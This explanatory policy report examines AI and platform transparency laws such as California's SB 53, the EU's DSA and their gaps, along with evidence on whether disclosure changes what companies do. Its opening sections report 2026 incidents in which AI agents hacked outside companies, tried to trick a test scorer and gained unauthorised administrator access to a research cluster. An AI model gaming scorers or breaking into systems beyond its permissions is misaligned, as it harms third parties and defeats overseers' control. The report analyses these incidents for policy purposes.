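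Arnold and Llerena object mainly that nobody can settle such questions without a detailed investigation, and that the purpose of an incident report is to alert the government that one may be needed. They would require reports of unexpected events that reveal dangerous capabilities or failed safeguards, even if nobody was harmed.

A broader definition alone would not have given the public much information. OpenAI linked its agents to the breach on 20 July. If the incident had qualified, SB 53 would have given the company until 4 August to send the state a short confidential description. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July and later published far more than the law would have required.

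But OpenAI also decided what outsiders could examine. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe spending six days on OpenAI's premises, where the company gave them about 1,300 agent transcripts, including the agents' reasoning. This access let them correct an important mistake about why the agents attacked Hugging Face. According to earlier accounts, the agents were trying to steal the answers to their test. The investigators found that the agents already had a way to produce the answers and were mostly trying to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick it.

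Mission Local reported that the investigators agreed, at OpenAI's request, not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked or how it had handled the incident. They looked only at events up to 13 July, and over the next six days the agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* points out that the investigation did not cover this and that OpenAI wrote little about it. Redwood Research noted that the investigators had not seen OpenAI's report before publication and that confirming its claims was outside their remit.

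The limits matter because the biggest open question is about OpenAI's management. In late May, one of its teams saw cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using the message board. OpenAI acknowledged that it should have responded sooner to some early signals. An outside investigator with access to staff records might have established who knew what and why the tests continued.

### Other disclosures in 2026

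Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that their targets were real. It found no attempt at concealment, so these incidents are even less likely than OpenAI's to meet SB 53's deception trigger.

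ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026) records the disclosures from other companies that followed. Meta said one of its models had hacked another company. Google confirmed that Gemini had hacked three companies in May, but only after *The Wall Street Journal* asked about it. An OpenAI agent entered an Australian government health statistics portal on 18 June, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI took too long to reveal it. Hugging Face had also made its disclosure before OpenAI did, so several of the best-known cases came out at least partly because someone other than the developer knew about them. Nobody can tell how many incidents unknown to outsiders remain undisclosed.

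Meta's case also shows why developers need to see each other's incident reports. Irregular, the security company running the tests, said the cause was a test-environment problem that Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier. Because Anthropic's disclosure was public, it could warn Irregular's other customers. A confidential report under SB 53 might not have reached them, because the law lets California pass reports to other parts of government but doesn't provide for sharing them with other developers.

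### What governments did next

On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against the year before. It wanted the law to require companies to monitor models during training and testing for serious incidents such as break-ins, and to meet stricter cybersecurity standards. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), one technology executive said such rules could also protect OpenAI's lead, since smaller rivals would struggle with the cost. That concern is a reason to examine who would have to comply, but it doesn't make the proposal wrong. OpenAI had not been running its monitors on the tests that led to agents breaching Hugging Face, and it later estimated that its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach.

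Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety plans in September, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed, according to *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (CalMatters, 2026). The resulting recommendations came out on 18 November. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists wider incident reporting, state-set safety standards, independent testing throughout training and deployment, and power to order an emergency shutdown. The recommendations do not yet have the force of law. They go well beyond disclosure and beyond the approach that *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes, in which companies design their own safety practices and the government checks their claims.

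Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the European Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as December 2026. The Commission had already asked both companies how they contain and test their models. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think the AI Act's exemption for research covers this kind of testing. The EU defines an incident more broadly than California does, but if these lawyers are right, it may be unable to apply that definition to a model that is still in the laboratory.

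### Models that companies use only internally

SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it makes a model available to others for use. Giving outsiders access mainly to develop or evaluate the model doesn't count. OpenAI never intended to release the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, so the company would never have had to publish a report about it.

Some disclosure duties apply even to models that a company uses only internally. A developer's safety framework must address internal use, and the developer must report incidents whether or not the model is public. The confidential summaries deal specifically with internal use, but they cover only the assessments a company has made. Arnold and Llerena warn that if a law requires companies to report their assessments without setting a minimum standard for them, companies have an incentive to assess less.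 In California, the developer can specify a different schedule for the summaries, while in New York the state has to agree to it.

Arnold and Llerena recommend periodic reports on non-public models. Tying reports to a release encourages companies to rush their assessments just before it, a problem METR has also raised. A fixed schedule would avoid that and also cover models a company never releases. This is an argument for something closer to the original transparency report, though they accept that much of the information would have to stay confidential.

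### Capable models below the compute threshold

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Kaplan attributed most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms, which let developers build a stronger model with the same computing power. A fixed compute threshold will therefore miss increasingly capable models as algorithms improve.

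Whether SB 53 already fails to cover these Claude models depends on how Anthropic counted the computing power used to train them. The statute counts computing power used for the original training run and for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. A developer that builds a new model on top of an old one must add together the computing power it used for both. If Anthropic's totals include everything the statute counts, most of its 2026 models fall outside the law's definition of a frontier model. If the totals cover only the final stage of training, some of the models could still meet that definition.

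Anthropic would probably remain a frontier developer either way, because a single model above the threshold is enough. But SB 53's main duties apply only to frontier models. The law doesn't require a transparency report for a model below the threshold, and it only encourages developers to report critical safety incidents involving one. Anthropic publishes system cards anyway, but a more secretive company could use this gap to disclose nothing about its best model if that model were below the threshold.

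California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to these definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after. It must consider whether outsiders can verify which models the law covers. This is difficult when the threshold is based on computing power because, as the index showed, most companies keep their figures secret. The department can only make recommendations, so changing the threshold would take a new law. The EU's lower threshold probably covers many of the models California's misses, but also more models that pose little danger.

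### The free-speech limit

American companies can challenge a disclosure law as compelled speech under the First Amendment. The most relevant precedent is *X Corp. v. Bonta*, which concerned a 2022 California law that resembled parts of the DSA. The law required large social media companies to report twice a year on how they defined and moderated hate speech, extremism, disinformation, harassment and foreign political interference.

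In September 2024, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that these requirements probably violated the First Amendment. It reasoned that the reports would force a company to reveal its opinions on politically contested categories of speech, so it applied strict scrutiny, the hardest constitutional test for a law to pass. California settled the case in February 2025, agreeing not to enforce those provisions and to pay about $345,000 towards X's legal fees.

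The decision left room for narrower laws. The judges suggested that a state might require a company to disclose whether it moderated certain categories of speech, without making it define those categories. Courts also apply a more lenient test when a state requires businesses to disclose factual, uncontroversial information about what they sell. An AI model's release date and supported languages should easily qualify for that test. Risk assessments are more vulnerable to challenge, since a developer could argue that the danger of an AI catastrophe is a matter of opinion and that SB 53 forces it to publish an opinion. California could answer that SB 53 lets each company set its own risk thresholds and requires it to describe only its own products and practices.

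In March 2026, a federal district judge refused xAI's request to suspend AB 2013, a separate California law that requires AI developers to publish a summary of their training data. The ruling was preliminary. Because it concerned facts about how a company made its product, it offers more support for SB 53's basic disclosures than for its risk summaries.

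## Does disclosure change what companies do?

A court can decide whether a government may compel disclosure, but not whether disclosure does any good. The usual case for transparency reports is that companies behave better when outsiders can see what they do. That argument needs four premises:

- The reports are accurate, and readers can compare one company's with another's.
- They cover the conduct that matters.
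- Someone is in a position to use them.
- That use leads companies to change their conduct.

Most of the evidence comes from social media and telecommunications companies, which have published these reports for much longer than AI developers.

### Are the reports accurate and comparable?

The best test so far comes from the EU, because the DSA makes platforms disclose the same decisions twice, as totals in their transparency reports and one by one as statements of reasons. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compared the two for eight large platforms in the second half of 2025, the first period under the common templates. The study collected all 630 million statements the platforms had filed. The table shows how many actions each platform reported in each source as taken on its own initiative for breaches of its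 terms, and the two columns should match.

| Platform | Actions in its report | Actions in the database |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 171.8 million | 183.9 million |
| Instagram | 55.9 million | 53.1 million |
| Pinterest | 184.3 million | 168.6 million |
| TikTok | 258.7 million | 169.2 million |
| YouTube (advertisements) | 48.3 million | 49.0 million |
| YouTube (users' content) | 29.95 million | 0.17 million |
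| Snapchat | 19.8 million | 0.69 million |
| LinkedIn | 4.0 million | 0.15 million |
| X | 20.9 million | none |

YouTube reported about 176 times as many actions against users' content as appear in its statements. Its two figures for advertisements differ by less than 2%, so Google can evidently keep such records consistent.

The errors don't all go in the same direction, which looks more like disorganisation than concealment. Snapchat reported 2,961 actions that began with a notice about illegal content, but filed 1.76 million statements for such actions. Trujillo and colleagues suspect that some companies run the two systems separately. X had one of the best transparency reports of the eight and by far the worst database records. Nearly all of its roughly 218,000 statements described the content as synthetic media, and X claimed to have handled practically all of them without automation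 on the day the content appeared, which the researchers call implausible.

Some figures look wrong even without a second source. YouTube reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has 18 million residents. According to Google's report, a country's figure should not generally exceed its population plus its active businesses, which for the Netherlands would be about 26.5 million.

These errors arguably came to light because of the DSA's rules. Earlier researchers had to compare reports with the database by hand. Once the reports came in a common machine-readable format, three people could check eight companies within a few months. Nobody could have done that with Google's map in 2010. But finding a mismatch doesn't correct it, and outsiders can't tell which number is wrong without the platform's internal records.

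Appeals offer another possible check. Every time a platform reverses a removal on the original evidence, it admits an error. Three Meta employees, Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, give the example of a platform that removes a million posts and reverses 47,000 of the removals. At least 4.7% of its removals were wrong, even if the people who appealed were unrepresentative. If the platform had promised an error rate of at most 3%, it would have missed its target even if a third of the reversals were themselves mistakes. A low number of reversals doesn't show that the error rate is low, since many people never appeal.

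The paper is theoretical and doesn't test its claims against real data. It also points out that the DSA doesn't define "accuracy" or require platforms to set a target in advance, so a platform may have no target to be measured against.

AI developers have no equivalent of the EU database. Outsiders can rerun some of the tests in a system card, but only if the model is public. Until Illinois's audits begin in 2028, readers will mostly have to rely on what the developer reports.

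### Do the reports cover what matters?

A correct figure can still mislead. YouTube reported that its automated moderation of users' content classified 98.9% of items correctly (its accuracy) but caught only 0.15% of violations (its recall).

If YouTube's system checked a million items, its unrounded accuracy of 0.9892 would mean 10,800 mistakes. Because its recall is so low, nearly all of these would be violations it missed. The million items would contain about 10,800 violations, and the system would catch about 16. A filter that never removed anything would be almost exactly as accurate, because nearly 99% of the items are harmless. If YouTube had published only its accuracy, readers would have thought the system excellent.

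The recall figure may be faulty. For advertisements, YouTube reported a recall of 0.9996. The platforms also seem to have measured different things. TikTok reported an accuracy of 0.918, a recall of 0.938 and a precision (the share of flagged items that were violations) of 0.976. If these figures all describe the same set of items, about 96% of those items were violations, compared with about 1% for YouTube. TikTok may have tested mainly posts it already suspected.

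Snapchat's precision, recall and accuracy figures can't all describe the same set of items. A precision of 0.94 and a recall of 0.95 imply that at most about 11% of items were misclassified, but an accuracy of 0.84 implies 16%. Snapchat may have averaged figures from several countries. Whatever the explanation, ranking these platforms by accuracy would be meaningless.

A company can also leave conduct out of its report by controlling what falls into the category it has to disclose. From 2018, Germany's Network Enforcement Act made large social networks publish the number of complaints they received about illegal content. For the first half of that year, Twitter reported 265,000 complaints, YouTube 215,000 and Facebook 886, according to the Library of Congress' *Germany* (2019). Twitter and YouTube let users file a legal complaint directly from a post. Facebook put its form in the Help Center,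 so most people used the ordinary flagging button, and Facebook left those complaints out of its count.

Germany's Federal Office of Justice fined Facebook €2 million in July 2019 for publishing an incomplete report. The office had noticed discrepancies between that report and a separate one that Facebook published on enforcing its own rules (Drabiniok, 2019, *Federal Office for Justice fines Facebook*). Hiding the complaint form could even have removed the duty to report, which applied only to networks that received more than 100 complaints a year. Facebook's sister platform Instagram fell below that threshold.

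The fine had a limited effect. Peukert (2022), in *Das Netzwerkdurchsetzungsgesetz*, notes that it was the only fine from 1,462 proceedings opened by mid-2020, and that the case was still pending in October 2021. Facebook's count rose from 1,050 in the first half of 2019 to 4,274 in the second half, still a tiny fraction of what its rivals had reported. Peukert also found that the platforms checked posts against their own rules first, and against German law only if a post broke none of those rules. By 2021, only a very small share of YouTube's removals fell into the statutory category.

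California's SB 53 has a similar weakness. The state's annual summary of critical safety incidents could be accurate and still leave out the break-in at Hugging Face if officials decided that it didn't meet the law's definition.

### Who can use them?

*Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007) examines eighteen disclosure policies, including corporate financial reporting, nutrition labels and school report cards. It concludes that such policies are often ineffective or counterproductive because the information is incomplete, incomprehensible or irrelevant to the people it is meant for. Policies also have to keep ahead of companies looking for loopholes.

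Fung and colleagues argue that disclosure, when it works, sets off a chain reaction. People use the new information in their decisions, such as where to shop. The company notices that their behaviour has changed and takes that into account in its own decisions. Disclosure fails if people ignore the information, or if the company loses nothing when they act on it.

Restaurant hygiene grades are the standard example of successful disclosure. In 1998 Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to post the letter grade from their health inspection in the window. Jin and Leslie found in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* that inspection scores rose and that diners began to respond to differences in hygiene. According to Fung and colleagues' Transparency Policy Project, the share of restaurants with an A grew from 58% to 83% by 2003. Revenue rose 5.7% at restaurants with an A and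 fell 1% at those with a C.

The grades changed what diners chose and how restaurants scored, but they may not have made the food safer. Jin and Leslie also found a 20% drop in hospitalisations for foodborne illness, but *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) showed that this result did not hold with better data and methods. The largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had hit the south of the state before grading began, so illness there would have fallen anyway as the outbreak faded.

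Even the partial success of restaurant hygiene grades depended on conditions that don't hold for AI. A diner sees the grade while choosing where to eat, can go next door instead, and is the one who gets sick if the kitchen is dirty. The grade also comes from a public inspector, whereas a company writes its own transparency report.

Ordinary chatbot users are poorly placed to use safety disclosures the way diners use restaurant hygiene grades. A system card is a long technical document, and the risks SB 53 is about, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon, fall mostly on people other than the customer, so a customer who picks a more dangerous model because it writes better code gives up very little.

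Corporate customers have more bargaining power and can pay experts to read the documents. It is unclear how much they care about disclosure, but IBM and Writer, the two highest scorers in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, sell mainly to businesses.

Watchdogs and journalists read these documents closely. The Midas Project used OpenAI's published safety framework to accuse the company of breaking SB 53. But a watchdog can't withhold purchases as a customer can, so its influence depends on embarrassing the company or persuading a regulator to act.

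Regulators can compel changes, but more than two years after the DSA came into force, they too were still relying on companies to flag problems. In *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks* (December 2025), Scott found that the regulators' overview of the platforms' first risk assessments and audits under the law mostly summarised what companies and outside groups had already said.

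Other developers and their contractors may be the readers most likely to act on a disclosure. When Anthropic disclosed the test-environment fault that also affected Meta, companies using the same contractor had an obvious reason to read the disclosure and could respond to it.

### Does that use change conduct?

Parsons (2017), in *The (In)effectiveness of Voluntarily Produced Transparency Reports*, applied Fung and colleagues' account to telecommunications companies that publish how often governments ask for customers' data. He found that the reports had changed some corporate behaviour but had largely failed to make governments more accountable. The corporate changes may have been modest, since the only one mentioned in the study's abstract, in Citizen Lab's *Chris Parsons on the (in)effectiveness of voluntarily produced transparency reports* (2017), is that companies may put more information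 in their reports.

In their transparency reports, Canadian companies routinely left out the ways they voluntarily helped government surveillance. Readers could see how many requests the government sent, but not how the companies had made those requests easier to fulfil.

*Mixed traditions*, a follow-up by Parsons and Ben Ballard, examined reports from 13 telecommunications companies in Canada, Britain and the United States between 2013 and 2020. Even the reporting had improved unevenly. Only AT&T, Verizon and Telefónica fully disclosed the types of request, the number of each, the share they complied with and how many customers were affected. Shaw, a Canadian company, gave its numbers in ranges such as 0 to 100.

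Parsons's study can't show that the reports caused the changes he found. Edward Snowden's revelations in 2013 put pressure on many of the same companies, and they might have changed their behaviour even if they had published nothing.

Google's figures on American requests for user data have the same problem. The United States made 4,287 requests in the first half of 2010 and 10,918 in the first half of 2013, according to Threatpost's *U.S. Government Requests for Google User Data Doubled Since 2010* (2013). Google provided at least some data in response to 94% of requests in the second half of 2010 but only 83% in the first half of 2013.

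Google complied with 83% of 10,918 requests, or about 9,060, more than twice as many as it had received in total in the first half of 2010. Users were therefore not obviously better protected, even though the falling compliance rate looks like growing resistance, which publicity may have encouraged.

The rising number of requests does not show that transparency failed. Salgado (2013), in *Government requests for user information double over three years*, noted that use of Google's services was also growing, so requests per user may have risen much less. Google might have become stricter, or the police might have sent more badly drafted or overly broad requests. The published totals don't show which happened, and they omit some national security requests that the US government barred Google from disclosing.

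A convincing test would compare similar companies, some required to report and some not, but there are too few frontier AI developers for that to work well. The evidence that disclosure changes conduct is therefore weak, especially for AI, though nobody has shown that it has no effect.

### The argument over disclosure laws

One defence of disclosure laws is that they produce evidence for later laws, even if companies don't behave better straight away. Ziosi and 12 co-writers, in a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that regulate AI too early may lock in rules that don't work, while those that wait may leave the public exposed to serious harm. The "trust but verify" approach of SB 53 is supposed to ease the dilemma by producing this evidence, much of it from the companies, which have most of the expertise.

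AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) likewise calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Both arguments are plausible, but they depend on the law producing evidence that governments wouldn't otherwise get. In 2026 the most useful evidence, the reports on the Hugging Face attack, came from disclosures that SB 53 didn't require. The Carnegie group accepts that California must still ensure it gets enough information about serious incidents.

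Others object that disclosure replaces duties to make AI safe. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* argues that SB 53 "merely provides disclosure of intentions". The vetoed SB 1047 would have prohibited some deployments, required audits and created a dedicated regulator. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that lawmakers also weakened SB 53 after lobbying by the technology industry. *The Transparency Trap* (Hess, 2019) raised a related concern about laws that rely on companies' sustainability reports to protect human rights.

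The worry that disclosure will displace stricter rules is reasonable, because a disclosure law lets politicians say they have acted and gives companies an easy concession to offer. But the Stanford analysis itself notes that California had already rejected the stronger provisions, so the realistic alternative to SB 53 may have been no law at all. Illinois added mandatory audits less than a year after California passed SB 53, and California is now considering stricter measures too. Disclosure evidently didn't rule these out, though the break-ins of 2026 may have done more than SB 53 to put stricter measures on California's agenda.

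A third group thinks the burden of mandatory reporting outweighs its benefits. Scott describes a push within the EU for deregulation and US government criticism that the DSA is akin to censorship. AI companies worry that reporting would take up staff time and expose trade secrets. The data may also be too poor to justify the effort. Eight platforms filed 630 million statements of reasons in six months, but Trujillo and colleagues advise caution in drawing conclusions from them.

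This objection is stronger against the DSA, which requires a record of every moderation decision, than against California's SB 53. A developer that already publishes a detailed system card has little to add under SB 53. The burden is therefore low, but the public may also learn little that the developer would not have published anyway.
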